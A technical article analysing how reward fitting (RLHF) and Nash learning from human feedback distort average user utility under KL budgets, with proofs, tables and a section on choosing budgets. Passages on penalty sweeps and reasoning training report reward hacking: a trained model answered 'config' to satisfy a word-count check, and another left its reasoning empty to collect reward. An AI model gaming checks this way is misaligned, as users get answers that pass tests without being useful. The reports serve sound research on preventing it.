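Python users mildly prefer the manual ($a$) to Fortran code ($b$), but they like Python code ($c$) so much more than either that they almost always choose it. As a result, they choose $a$ over $c$ only about one percentage point more often than they choose $b$ over $c$. Fortran users are indifferent between $a$ and $c$ and strongly prefer $b$ to $c$, so for them the difference is 49 points in favor of $b$. Weighted by group size, the Fortran users add 3.1 points to $b$'s lead over $a$ and the Python users subtract 1.1.

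The same comparison works for every larger $\beta$. The minority adds $\delta\,(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)$ to $b$'s lead, which is at least $\delta/3$ once $\beta\ge2$. The majority takes away

$$(1-\delta)\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(\beta-1)\big)\le(1-\delta)\,e^{1-\beta}=\frac{e}{10}\,\delta\approx0.27\,\delta,$$

since $1-\delta=\delta e^\beta/10$. So $b$ does better than $a$ against $c$. The rare direct comparisons between $a$ and $b$ count against $b$, but there are enough wordings of $c$ to outweigh them. (The paper gives the final margin in Borda score as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of answers. Its constants give about $0.23/m$, which is still positive.)

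At $\beta=5$, $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$ once $c$ has 19 or more wordings. Halpern and colleagues call such near-duplicates clones, and they describe the Borda rule's sensitivity to them as a natural problem for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. They also say that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Here it does the opposite, because users choose $c$ over $a$ so consistently that the data barely reflect how acceptable $a$ is.

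This matters only because the KL budget can keep RLHF from choosing $c$, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. Suppose the budget is one nat, and the reference policy gives all wordings of $c$ a total probability of $\varepsilon$ and splits the rest equally between $a$ and $b$. By the entropy inequality (in the paper's slightly looser form), no policy in the ball can give $c$ a probability above $2/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

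But moving all the probability to $a$ or to $b$ takes only $\log\frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}$ nats, or just over 0.693. (The paper's short proof sets the budget at $\log 2$, which is too small by about $\varepsilon$. The full proof uses one nat.) RLHF can therefore choose either, and it chooses $b$, which has a higher fitted reward than $a$. With the reward of $c$ set to 0, the fitted rewards at $\beta=5$ are $-2.61$ for $b$ and $-2.97$ for $a$.

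The proof has to rule out that RLHF leaves much probability on $a$. Suppose $c$ can get at most $\eta$. Always giving $b$ is allowed and earns $r(b)$, so RLHF's policy must earn at least that. Its only advantage is the small probability of $c$, which is worth at most $\eta\,|r(b)|$, and every unit of probability on $a$ loses $r(b)-r(a)$. Hence

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(a)\le\eta\,\frac{|r(b)|}{r(b)-r(a)},$$

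which also becomes negligible as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The best policy in the ball almost always gives $a$, so the ratio of average utilities approaches

$$\frac{U(a)}{U(b)}=\frac{(1-\delta)/\beta}{\delta}=\frac{e^\beta}{10\,\beta}.$$

That is 3.0 at $\beta=5$ and 220 at $\beta=10$. RLHF also does worse than no training. At $\beta=5$, it halves the reference policy's average utility of 0.125.

The proof uses convenient constants, and others would give a worse ratio. At $\beta=5$, a Fortran minority of 2.3% would still put $b$ ahead if $c$ had more wordings, and the ratio would be 8.5. When $\beta$ is large, the absolute loss is small even if the ratio is large, because the best policy's average utility is only about $1/\beta$. At $\beta=10$, average utility falls by a factor of 220, but the drop is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

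### How rare the favourite has to be

The proof requires the probability of $c$ to be below $e^{-\beta}$ under every policy in the ball, so that $c$ adds almost nothing to RLHF's average utility. This probability is capped at $2/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ must exceed $2e^\beta$. At $\beta=5$, $\varepsilon$ must be below about $10^{-129}$. The full condition also includes the ratio of fitted rewards in the bound on $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(a)$. With the rewards above, it requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-1067}$.

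Since $c$ stands for every wording of the answer that most users want, a reference policy worth training is unlikely to make it so rare.

We can solve for the two policies numerically at other values of $\varepsilon$. The table gives the best average utility in the one-nat ball divided by the average utility of RLHF's policy.

| Reference probability of c | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 1.2 |
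| 10⁻¹² | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻¹²⁹ | 2.9 | 67 |
| Limit as ε → 0 | 3.0 | 220 |

If the reference gives the Python answer once in a million tries, RLHF loses a third of the achievable utility at $\beta=5$ and less at $\beta=10$. Distortion no longer grows exponentially in $\beta$, because RLHF ranks $c$ correctly. After moving probability towards $b$, it uses the rest of its budget on $c$, and giving an answer that nearly everyone loves a few per cent of the time adds more utility than anything it does with $a$ and $b$. At $\beta=10$, its policy gives $c$ 9% of the time, which accounts for about three quarters of its average utility.

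Always giving $b$ leaves about 0.31 nats of the KL budget unused, which is enough to raise the probability of $c$ to at least $0.31/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. RLHF's policy must have at least as high an average reward as this mixture of $b$ and $c$, and since $a$ has a lower reward than $b$, it must give $c$ at least that probability. Its average utility therefore can't fall much below $0.31/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This floor is below the utility of $b$, roughly $10e^{-\beta}$, only if $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is above about $0.03\,e^\beta$. So in this example, a loss exponential in $\beta$ requires a reference probability whose logarithm is exponential in $\beta$, and a more careful proof couldn't avoid this.

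### The guarantee for Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not fit rewards. It estimates the win rate for each pair of answers and treats training as a game between two policies, both restricted to the KL ball. Each side draws an answer, and the side whose answer users prefer wins. NLHF picks the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi_{\text{NLHF}}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in B_\tau}\ \min_{\pi_2\in B_\tau}\ p(\pi_1\succ\pi_2),$$

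where $p(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$ is the chance that an answer from $\pi_1$ beats one from $\pi_2$. In the limit of the sorting example, where $c$ is out of reach, this policy gives $a$, because $a$ wins 68.5% of direct comparisons with $b$. It doesn't matter how rarely developers asked for that comparison, as long as they asked often enough to estimate the rate.

Gölz and colleagues prove that for every population, reference policy and budget, the distortion of NLHF is at most

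$$\frac\beta2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof compares the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines. For $t\ge0$ the curve is concave with slope $1/4$ at zero, so $\sigma(t)-\tfrac12\le t/4$. For $t$ between $-\beta$ and 0 it is convex, so it lies below the chord joining the two ends, and $\sigma(t)-\tfrac12\le\ell t$ with

$$\ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}\le\frac14.$$

Now put $t=\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))$. Utilities are never negative, so in both cases

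$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\le\beta\left(\tfrac14\,u(x)-\ell\,u(y)\right).$$

This is linear in the utilities, so we can average it over users and over answers:

$$p(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\tfrac12\le\beta\left(\tfrac14\,U(\pi_1)-\ell\,U(\pi_2)\right).$$

The game is symmetric, and either side can win half the time on average by copying the other. The NLHF policy therefore wins at least half the time against every policy in the ball. One of those policies is $\pi^*$, the one with the highest average utility. Setting $\pi_1=\pi_{\text{NLHF}}$ and $\pi_2=\pi^*$ makes the left side at least zero, so

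$$\frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi_{\text{NLHF}})}\le\frac{1}{4\ell}=\frac\beta2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At any KL budget, $\pi^*$ is one of the opponents that NLHF must at least tie, so nobody needs to know which policy it is.

The proof requires only that the KL ball be convex and closed, which ensures that the game has an equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore also holds for a limit on chi-squared divergence, and the same reasoning covers a cap on the density ratio. The guarantee also extends to NLHF with a KL penalty, by the equivalence between caps and penalties.

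Gölz and colleagues give the example of a user who picks a worthless answer over an ideal one 1% of the time. Then $\beta=\log 99\approx4.6$ and the distortion is at most 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. This bound still guarantees only 43% of the achievable utility.

With finitely many comparisons, the guarantee has an error term that depends on how often developers sample the least common answer. If users make one comparison each and the 596 answers are equally likely, the error is small only when the number of users is much larger than $596^2$, or about 355,000. A real model has far more possible answers, so a practical version would have to generalise from the pairs people compared to pairs they didn't, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory also treats each prompt separately, and Gölz and colleagues report no experiments with language models.

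### No method can do better from single comparisons

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than NLHF. To see why, suppose one answer, $a$, is worth 1 to a minority and 0 to everyone else. All the other answers are worth a small amount $s$ to the majority and 0 to the minority. Choose the minority's share $q$ so that $a$ wins exactly half of its comparisons:

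$$q\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)=(1-q)\,\big(\sigma(\beta s)-\tfrac12\big).$$

Every comparison is now a fair coin flip, so the data contain no information about which answer is $a$. With many answers, a method will almost certainly choose one of the others. The ratio of average utilities is

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\,s}=\frac{\sigma(\beta s)-\frac12}{s\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12\big)},$$

which approaches $1/(4\ell)$ as $s$ goes to zero. With $\beta=5$ and $s=0.01$, a minority of 2.5% is enough to balance the win rates, and $a$ is about 2.5 times as good on average as any other answer.

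The information is lost because $\sigma$ flattens out. The minority cares a hundred times as much about $a$ as the majority cares about the alternatives, but the minority's choice probabilities are only about 40 times as far from 1/2. If $\sigma$ were linear, win rates would reveal average utilities. The loss gets worse as $\beta$ rises and users become more consistent, because their choices then reveal more about which answer they prefer and less about how much they prefer it.

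If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle identify $a$ from patterns within one person's choices. The lower bound then applies only to methods that give little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. RLHF and NLHF both meet this condition.

### RLHF without a binding budget

When the budget is large enough to allow any policy, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most the square of NLHF's bound. The proof uses the linear inequality twice. Let $\hat x$ be the Borda winner and $x^*$ the answer with the highest average utility. Borda scores average one half over $\mu$, so the winner scores at least one half. The inequality then gives

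$$U(\mu)\le\frac{1}{4\ell}\,U(\hat x),$$

which means that the winner can't be much worse than a typical answer in the comparisons. The winner also scores at least as high as $x^*$. Applying the inequality to both scores gives

$$\ell\,U(x^*)\le\tfrac14\,U(\hat x)+\left(\tfrac14-\ell\right)U(\mu).$$

Substituting the first result into the second yields $U(x^*)\le U(\hat x)/(4\ell)^2$.

The first step fails inside a small ball. In the sorting example, the answer that RLHF ends up with has a Borda score of 7%, because it loses nearly all its comparisons with an answer the policy can't use. RLHF's answer can therefore be far worse than a typical answer in the comparisons.

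Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's worst case is always somewhat worse than NLHF's, even without a KL budget. The values below follow from their formulas.

| β | NLHF, any budget | RLHF without a budget: at least | RLHF without a budget: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large $\beta$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice NLHF's distortion, and at most about $\beta^2/4$. DPO gives the same policy as RLHF in this model, so the same bounds apply to DPO.

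The upper bound for RLHF assumes that developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. If they don't, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any fixed $\beta$, and this again doesn't require a KL budget. The construction has three equally common types of user and a long sequence of answers. At $\beta=5$, all three types value the first answer at one third. The second is worth 0 to one type and 0.488 to each of the others. It beats the first in 50.9% of comparisons, although its average utility is slightly lower, at 0.325. The third beats the second 52.3% of the time and has an average utility of 0.305. The sequence continues this way, and the averages approach zero.

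If developers nearly always compare neighbours in this sequence, the fitted rewards increase from each answer to the next, so RLHF picks the last answer, which is the worst. NLHF keeps its guarantee because it uses each pair's win rate, regardless of how often that pair was compared.

### When the comparisons come from the reference policy

The bad example for the KL ball depends on a mismatch between $\mu$, the distribution the compared answers are drawn from, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Nearly all the comparisons involve the Python answer $c$, which the reference policy almost never gives. If developers had drawn the answers from the reference policy, they would mostly have compared $a$ with $b$, and RLHF would have learned that users prefer $a$. At $\beta=5$, $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$ only if $c$ makes up at least 90% of the draws. Gölz and colleagues left open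 how well RLHF does in general when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards, for several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the log density ratio between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a range the paper calls representative, the distortion grows as $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$, and no method could improve on that by more than a constant factor.

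The two papers agree on the sorting example, although one finds exponential distortion and the other calls RLHF a decent way to maximise average utility. The Python answer makes up nearly all of $\mu$ but only $\varepsilon$ of the reference, so $B$ is about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which the proof requires to exceed $2e^\beta$. A bound of order $\beta B$ is therefore also exponential in $\beta$, and the example's actual ratio of $e^\beta/(10\beta)$ is well below it.

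The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But $B$ can easily be large for long answers, because log ratios add up over tokens. If the comparisons come from a different model, and some 500-token answer is 0.1 nats per token more likely under that model than under the reference, then $B$ is at least 50. At $\beta=5$, a bound of order $\beta B$ would be in the hundreds, which guarantees the average user almost nothing. RLHF could do better in practice, since the bound covers the worst population of users. Still, the bound gives developers a reason to collect comparisons between answers that the reference policy produced, or to use NLHF if they can't.

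RLHF may remain somewhat worse than NLHF even when the distributions match. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ still applies to RLHF without clipping, compared with $\beta/2$ for NLHF.

### Utility out of reach and utility wasted

Distortion measures only part of what users lose. The ratio between the best average utility of any policy and the average utility users actually get is the product of two factors:

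$$\frac{\max_\pi U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}=\frac{\max_\pi U(\pi)}{\max_{\pi\in B_\tau}U(\pi)}\times\frac{\max_{\pi\in B_\tau}U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}.$$

The first factor is the utility lost because the KL ball excludes better policies, and it is the same for every method. The second is the utility the method loses inside the ball, and distortion is the worst-case value of this second factor. A method with a distortion of 1 can still give users very little utility, because distortion doesn't include the first factor.

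The next table gives both factors for RLHF in the sorting example, with $\beta=5$ and a more plausible reference probability of one in a million for the Python answer.

| Budget τ | Best average utility in the ball | RLHF's average utility | Factor lost to the ball | Factor RLHF wastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.100 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.152 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
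| 5 | 0.475 | 0.422 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 13.8 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At every budget that binds, the KL ball excludes more utility than RLHF fails to achieve within it. The proof's example differs only because its $\varepsilon$ is so small. In the small-$\varepsilon$ limit, with $\beta=10$, the ball lowers the achievable average utility by a factor of 10, and RLHF falls short of the best policy in the ball by a factor of 220.

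A small KL budget does not protect users from a badly fitted reward here. With 0.1 nats, RLHF lowers average utility from 0.125 to 0.100, because moving probability from the manual to the Fortran code raises the fitted reward with the least KL divergence. With one nat, RLHF can also make the Python answer more common, and users end up better off than under the reference policy.

With a KL budget of one nat, replacing RLHF with NLHF would raise average utility from 0.152 to about 0.218, and no method could raise it above 0.225. Exceeding that limit requires a larger budget or a better reference policy. If the reference policy gave the Python answer once in a thousand tries instead of once in a million, the best policy within one nat would have an average utility of about 0.315.

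## Choosing the budget in practice

In the sorting example, users needed a larger budget to get the Python answer they wanted. But a larger budget also raises the cap on the probability of every harmful answer, because KL divergence doesn't depend on whether a rare answer is good or bad. A developer setting $\tau$ therefore has to consider both kinds of answer together.

### Computing a budget from two options

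Take one prompt, or one type of prompt, and name two classes of answers. The useful class has reference probability $\varepsilon_u$, and the developer wants the trained model to give it with probability at least $p$. The harmful class has reference probability $\varepsilon_h$ and should stay at or below some limit $\alpha$. If $p$ is above $\varepsilon_u$ and $\alpha$ is above $\varepsilon_h$, the budget has to satisfy

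$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon_u)\le\tau\le\mathrm{kl}(\alpha\,\|\,\varepsilon_h).$$

A workable budget is large enough that some policy in the KL ball gives the useful class often enough, but small enough that no policy in the ball gives the harmful class too often.

Suppose the shop's chatbot asks for the order number 39% of the time and promises refunds 1% of the time. The shop wants to raise the first rate to 50% and keep the second at or below 5%. The first goal requires a budget of at least 0.025 nats and the second a budget of at most 0.041, so 0.03 works. Asking for the order number 80% of the time would require 0.35 nats, and refund promises could then reach 17.5%.

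Rare answers make the conflict much worse. Raising a useful answer's probability from one in a million to 50% takes 6.2 nats. The same budget allows a harmful answer with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$, a million times rarer than the useful one, to reach 24.5%. Keeping that harmful answer at or below 1% requires a budget of 0.22 nats, which would let the useful answer reach only 2.4%. For 6.2 nats to be safe by this standard, the harmful answer's reference probability would have to be about $10^{-272}$.

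A policy can't reach both caps at once, though, because the two answers share one budget. If the trained policy gives the useful answer with probability $p$, the formula for merging answers into two groups leaves at most

$$\frac{\tau-\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon_u)}{1-p}$$

nats for changes among the other answers. Suppose a developer measures a divergence of 7 nats after training and finds that the useful answer appears half the time. Only 1.57 nats remain for the other answers, so the harmful one can have a probability of at most 3.3%. From the divergence alone, the cap would be 27%. It's therefore worth measuring how often the trained model gives the useful answer, even if the concern is safety.

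### Estimating the reference probabilities

If a team draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and none is harmful, it can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon_h$ is below about $3/n$. A million clean draws give an upper limit of $3\times10^{-6}$, at which a one-nat budget allows the harmful class to reach 10.5%. Ten thousand clean draws give a cap of 18% with the same budget, so a hundred times as much sampling doesn't halve the cap. Cutting the budget to 0.01 nats lowers the cap far more, to 0.18% after a million clean draws.

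The team could also draw a million answers from the trained model. If none were harmful, the same rule would limit the probability of the harmful class to $3\times10^{-6}$ without a KL bound. Sampling the reference is useful mainly because the team can do it before training, and because the resulting cap covers every policy within the KL budget, including ones that a later change to the reward might produce.

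For the useful class, the danger is overestimating $\varepsilon_u$, which makes the budget too small. Suppose a correct proof appears three times in a million draws. The 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 0.6 to 8.8 in a million, so the budget needed to raise its probability to 50% is between 5.1 and 6.5 nats, which is precise enough for planning. If the proof never appears, the sample sets no upper limit on the budget needed.

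Scoring a known solution under the reference gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon_u$, but the limit is often far too low to be useful. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter model assigned to reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On some AIME 2024 problems that the smaller model had solved within a few thousand attempts, it gave the stronger model's tokens a typical probability of about 0.81. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of about $10^{-93}$. The smaller model could still solve these problems because there are so many other ways to write a correct solution.

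### Sweeping the penalty coefficient

Developers more often choose $\lambda$ by trying several values. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* for models trained to follow constraints a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The program doesn't check whether the reply answers the question. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, replied "config" and passed.

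The team trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven coefficients from 0 to 0.05. It tested the models on IFBench, a benchmark of such constraints, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. The table includes the team's own method, CALIF.

| Training | λ | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Program's reward | 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Program's reward | 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
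| CALIF | 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

The strongest penalty restored the original quality, but only by preventing almost all of the learning.

The formula for the penalised optimum predicts otherwise. At $\lambda=0.05$, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of an answer that earns a reward of 1 by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. If the reference obeys a constraint 22% of the time, the optimum obeys it practically always. The divergence is 1.5 nats, which subtracts 0.075 from the reward. A more likely explanation is that the penalty slowed learning and the $\lambda=0.05$ run ended far from its optimum. The model may instead have learned the training constraints but not the different ones in IFBench, but this is less likely because the run with $\lambda=0.001$ used the same training data and gained 19 points on IFBench.

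The formula doesn't predict the loss of quality either. Yoon and colleagues found that, across five model configurations, quality fell by 1.26 points even when both the original and the trained model's answers passed. Under the formula, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum, so the trained model's passing answers should be about as good as the reference's. A weak penalty does little to stop this drift. Suppose one type of answer makes up 1% of the reference's passing answers. A policy that gave only that type would lose 0.005 on the penalised objective at $\lambda=0.001$, compared with 0.23 at $\lambda=0.05$.

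CALIF instead changes the reward, using the reference policy to score how likely an answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. The word "config" is a very unlikely reply to a plain request for an explanation, so it gets a low score. Simply adding this likelihood to the reward failed because the model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict, and quality fell to 1.91.

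The final method, CALIF, gives a bonus only when the likelihood falls between two values computed before training. The lower value comes from the reference's answer to the request with the constraint, and the upper value from its answer without it. Below that range, an answer keeps its ordinary reward, and above it, the answer gets no reward. Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6%, while quality stayed about the same (4.51 before and 4.59 after). It also worked with no KL penalty. The sweep covers only one small model, but on that model a better reward clearly achieved what no choice of $\lambda$ did.

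### Reasoning training with little or no penalty

When a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems, the reward is harder to fool, and developers have greatly loosened the penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) finds that most papers still include a KL term, while some methods drop it and stabilise training in other ways. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops it. Matrenok and colleagues describe omitting the term from GRPO as common practice for this kind of reward.

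In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. With a penalty this weak, an answer with a reward of 1 has a probability below 50% under the optimal policy only if its reference probability is under about $10^{-4343}$, so the penalty has no practical effect on which answers that policy gives.

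Any benefit of the small KL penalty must therefore come from its effect on the course of training. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, training without the penalty made the model's token choices far less varied early on. The small penalty reduced this loss of variety, as did DAPO's method of letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Liu and colleagues think the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that have had no supervised training, which have to change a lot. Their own starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning.

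*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a similar result for questions about space and layout in videos. Training collapsed easily without a KL penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that this may be specific to the task. The model also learned to exploit the reward, for example by leaving the reasoning part of its answer empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers contained extra empty sections.

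Even with so small a coefficient, Liu and colleagues found that the KL term could come to dominate training and stall it. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they made the latest policy the new reference and restarted the optimiser. When they extended the first stage without a reset, performance on coding problems dropped sharply. The resets allowed training to continue through eight stages, but they removed any fixed limit on distance from the original model, because small steps from a moving reference can add up to almost any change.

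Resetting the reference has a similar effect to lowering the coefficient. If training reaches its optimum in each round, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so $i$ rounds produce the same policy as one round from the original reference with a coefficient of $\lambda/i$. For a one-in-a-million option at twice the threshold coefficient, the probability is 0.1% after one round, 50% after two and 99.9% after three.

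*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches in training with a learned reward. Lowering the coefficient to $\lambda/i$ in round $i$ worked better than keeping it fixed, and resets worked better still. Both approaches have the same ideal endpoint, so the difference must come from the path the policy takes during training. According to the paper, resets work better because they keep the policy near answers that the reward model scored accurately in the previous round.

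Ma and colleagues tried another kind of moving constraint. Their reference model corrects each of the policy's answers as little as possible, and the policy learns from the correction. In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and code, reward levelled off under a fixed KL penalty and eventually collapsed with no constraint, but kept rising with the corrections. The dialogue reward came from a learned model, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The code results are more convincing because the reward came from running tests. With a different, code-trained model, the method scored about 31% higher than DAPO, in relative terms, on four coding benchmarks. But like resets, it doesn't limit how far the policy can end up from where it started.

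### Whether training finds very rare answers

With penalties this weak, the KL term doesn't prevent a model from learning answers that its reference almost never gives. Researchers disagree about whether models learn such answers in practice. Some report that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, while NVIDIA's ProRL paper argues that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve.

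Wu and colleagues tested this on individual questions. They drew the same number of answers, often thousands, from a model before and after training, and recorded which questions each version solved at least once. For the second ProRL model, the trained version solved 48 questions that the original never did, and failed on 175 that the original solved. Both versions solved 2,388. The losses outnumbered the gains for every model they tested.

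The trained models were still much better on a single attempt. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% on the first attempt and the original model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the original 4% with one attempt, but ProRL scored 30% and the original 40% with 1,024. On three other puzzle types, however, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

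A "lost" question may still have a small chance of being solved. If a model solves a question once in $n$ attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in $n$ attempts, so two identical models would get different results on that question nearly half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is much too lopsided for that.

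Lucky guesses are a more serious problem for the comparison. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts on AIME 2024, the original model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL model 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers were much less varied than the original's, so it would also make fewer lucky guesses. They acknowledge that checking only the final answer can affect results at large sample sizes. Lucky guessing is a less plausible explanation for the losses on puzzles and code.

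Sampling is the most likely obstacle to learning rare answers. In the main NVIDIA recipe, the model answers each problem 16 times per visit, and the algorithm discards problems on which every attempt fails. A one-in-a-million answer therefore appears in about one of every 62,500 visits. The KL divergence needed is modest by comparison, since raising an answer's probability from one in 8,192 to 50% takes only 3.8 nats.

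Supervised training avoids this obstacle by showing the model complete solutions. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with supervised learning and with DAPO on the same mathematics dataset. The table shows the share of problems each version solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
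| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

Across six benchmarks, supervised training never reduced the total number of problems solved, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it on four. DAPO did better on several benchmarks when the model had few attempts. With a single attempt on Minerva, it scored 40.8%, against 36.0% for supervised training. These results make a reasonable case for using supervised training first, so that the model can find rare solutions, and then reinforcement learning, so that it finds them reliably.

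### Inferring a budget from behaviour

People who use a commercial model usually know neither its reference policy nor its training budget. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tries to infer a limit from how far a model's recommendations shift when the prompt changes. The reference here is the model's own behaviour under a neutral prompt. Suppose that it recommends option B with probability $q$. For an added instruction to make A the more likely choice, behaviour has to move by at least

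$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\tfrac12\,\middle\|\,1-q\right)$$

nats. That is 0.51 nats for a 90% preference, 1.61 for 99% and 2.76 for 99.9%.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, A and the more cautious B. In one, a food company's tests show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing (A) or halt production to find the source (B). Each model answered each dilemma 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three prompts that pushed towards A by stressing shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors.

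The clearest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Before that training, it preferred B in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its preference in 20 of 30 cases. Afterwards, it preferred B in 19 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its preference in only 5 of 57 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose B under the neutral prompt. Pressure reversed GPT's choice in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one. GPT's reversals were most common in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, and none occurred in those about honesty or physical safety.

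For the trained Llama model, reversals also became less common as the required divergence grew. At least one kind of pressure reversed the preference in two of the four dilemmas that required less than 0.3 nats, and in none of the nine that required more than 1 nat. This fits a limited budget, but it would also happen without one if pressure lowered the log-odds of B by a similar amount each time, because strong preferences would be harder to reverse than weak ones.

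Park presents the budget as inferred from behaviour, and it is different from $\tau$. A training budget compares two models on the same prompt. It doesn't limit how differently one model may behave on two prompts, so a model could stay close to its reference on every prompt and still reverse its advice when a user mentions a crisis. A failed reversal doesn't establish a limit either, since a different instruction might have worked. The measurements do show that training made Llama's recommendations harder to change with these prompts. Park also argues that flexibility and safety draw on the same budget. Training has a close parallel, since the same nats can make either a useful answer or a harmful one common.

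### Comparing the remedies

When no single budget satisfies both goals, a developer has to change something else. The table uses the same example as before, where the useful answer has a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ and should reach 50%, and the harmful answer has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$.

| Approach | Budget for the useful answer (nats) | Cap on the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
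| Wider budget | 6.2 | 24.5% |
| Better reference, which gives the useful answer 10% of the time | 0.51 | 2.2% |
| The same, but the harmful answer is also 1,000 times as likely | 0.51 | 3.1% |
| Separate budget of 0.01 nats on dangerous prompts | 6.2 | 0.05% |

A wider budget is the simplest remedy, and may be acceptable if the reward is reliable and harmful answers receive little of it, since there is then no incentive to raise their probability toward the cap. But the developer is then relying on the reward, and the budget protects users very little if the reward is unreliable.

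Improving the reference through supervised training is usually the better choice. It reduces the budget needed for the useful answer by a factor of twelve, and a moderate increase in the harmful answer's reference probability does little damage. However, the KL budget doesn't limit the supervised stage. If that stage raised the harmful answer's probability to 1%, the cap would return to 22.5%. Qi and colleagues needed only six gradient steps to make a safe model harmful, so a developer should estimate $\varepsilon_h$ again for the new reference before relying on the cap.

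Separate budgets work well when the useful and harmful answers belong to different prompts. A developer could allow 6.2 nats on mathematics problems and 0.01 on questions about weapons. This requires a way to tell the prompts apart. If a classifier mistakenly gave 1% of the dangerous prompts the wide budget, the harmful answer's worst-case probability, averaged over dangerous prompts, would rise from 0.05% to about 0.3%. Separate budgets can't help when the same prompt has both a useful and a harmful rare answer.

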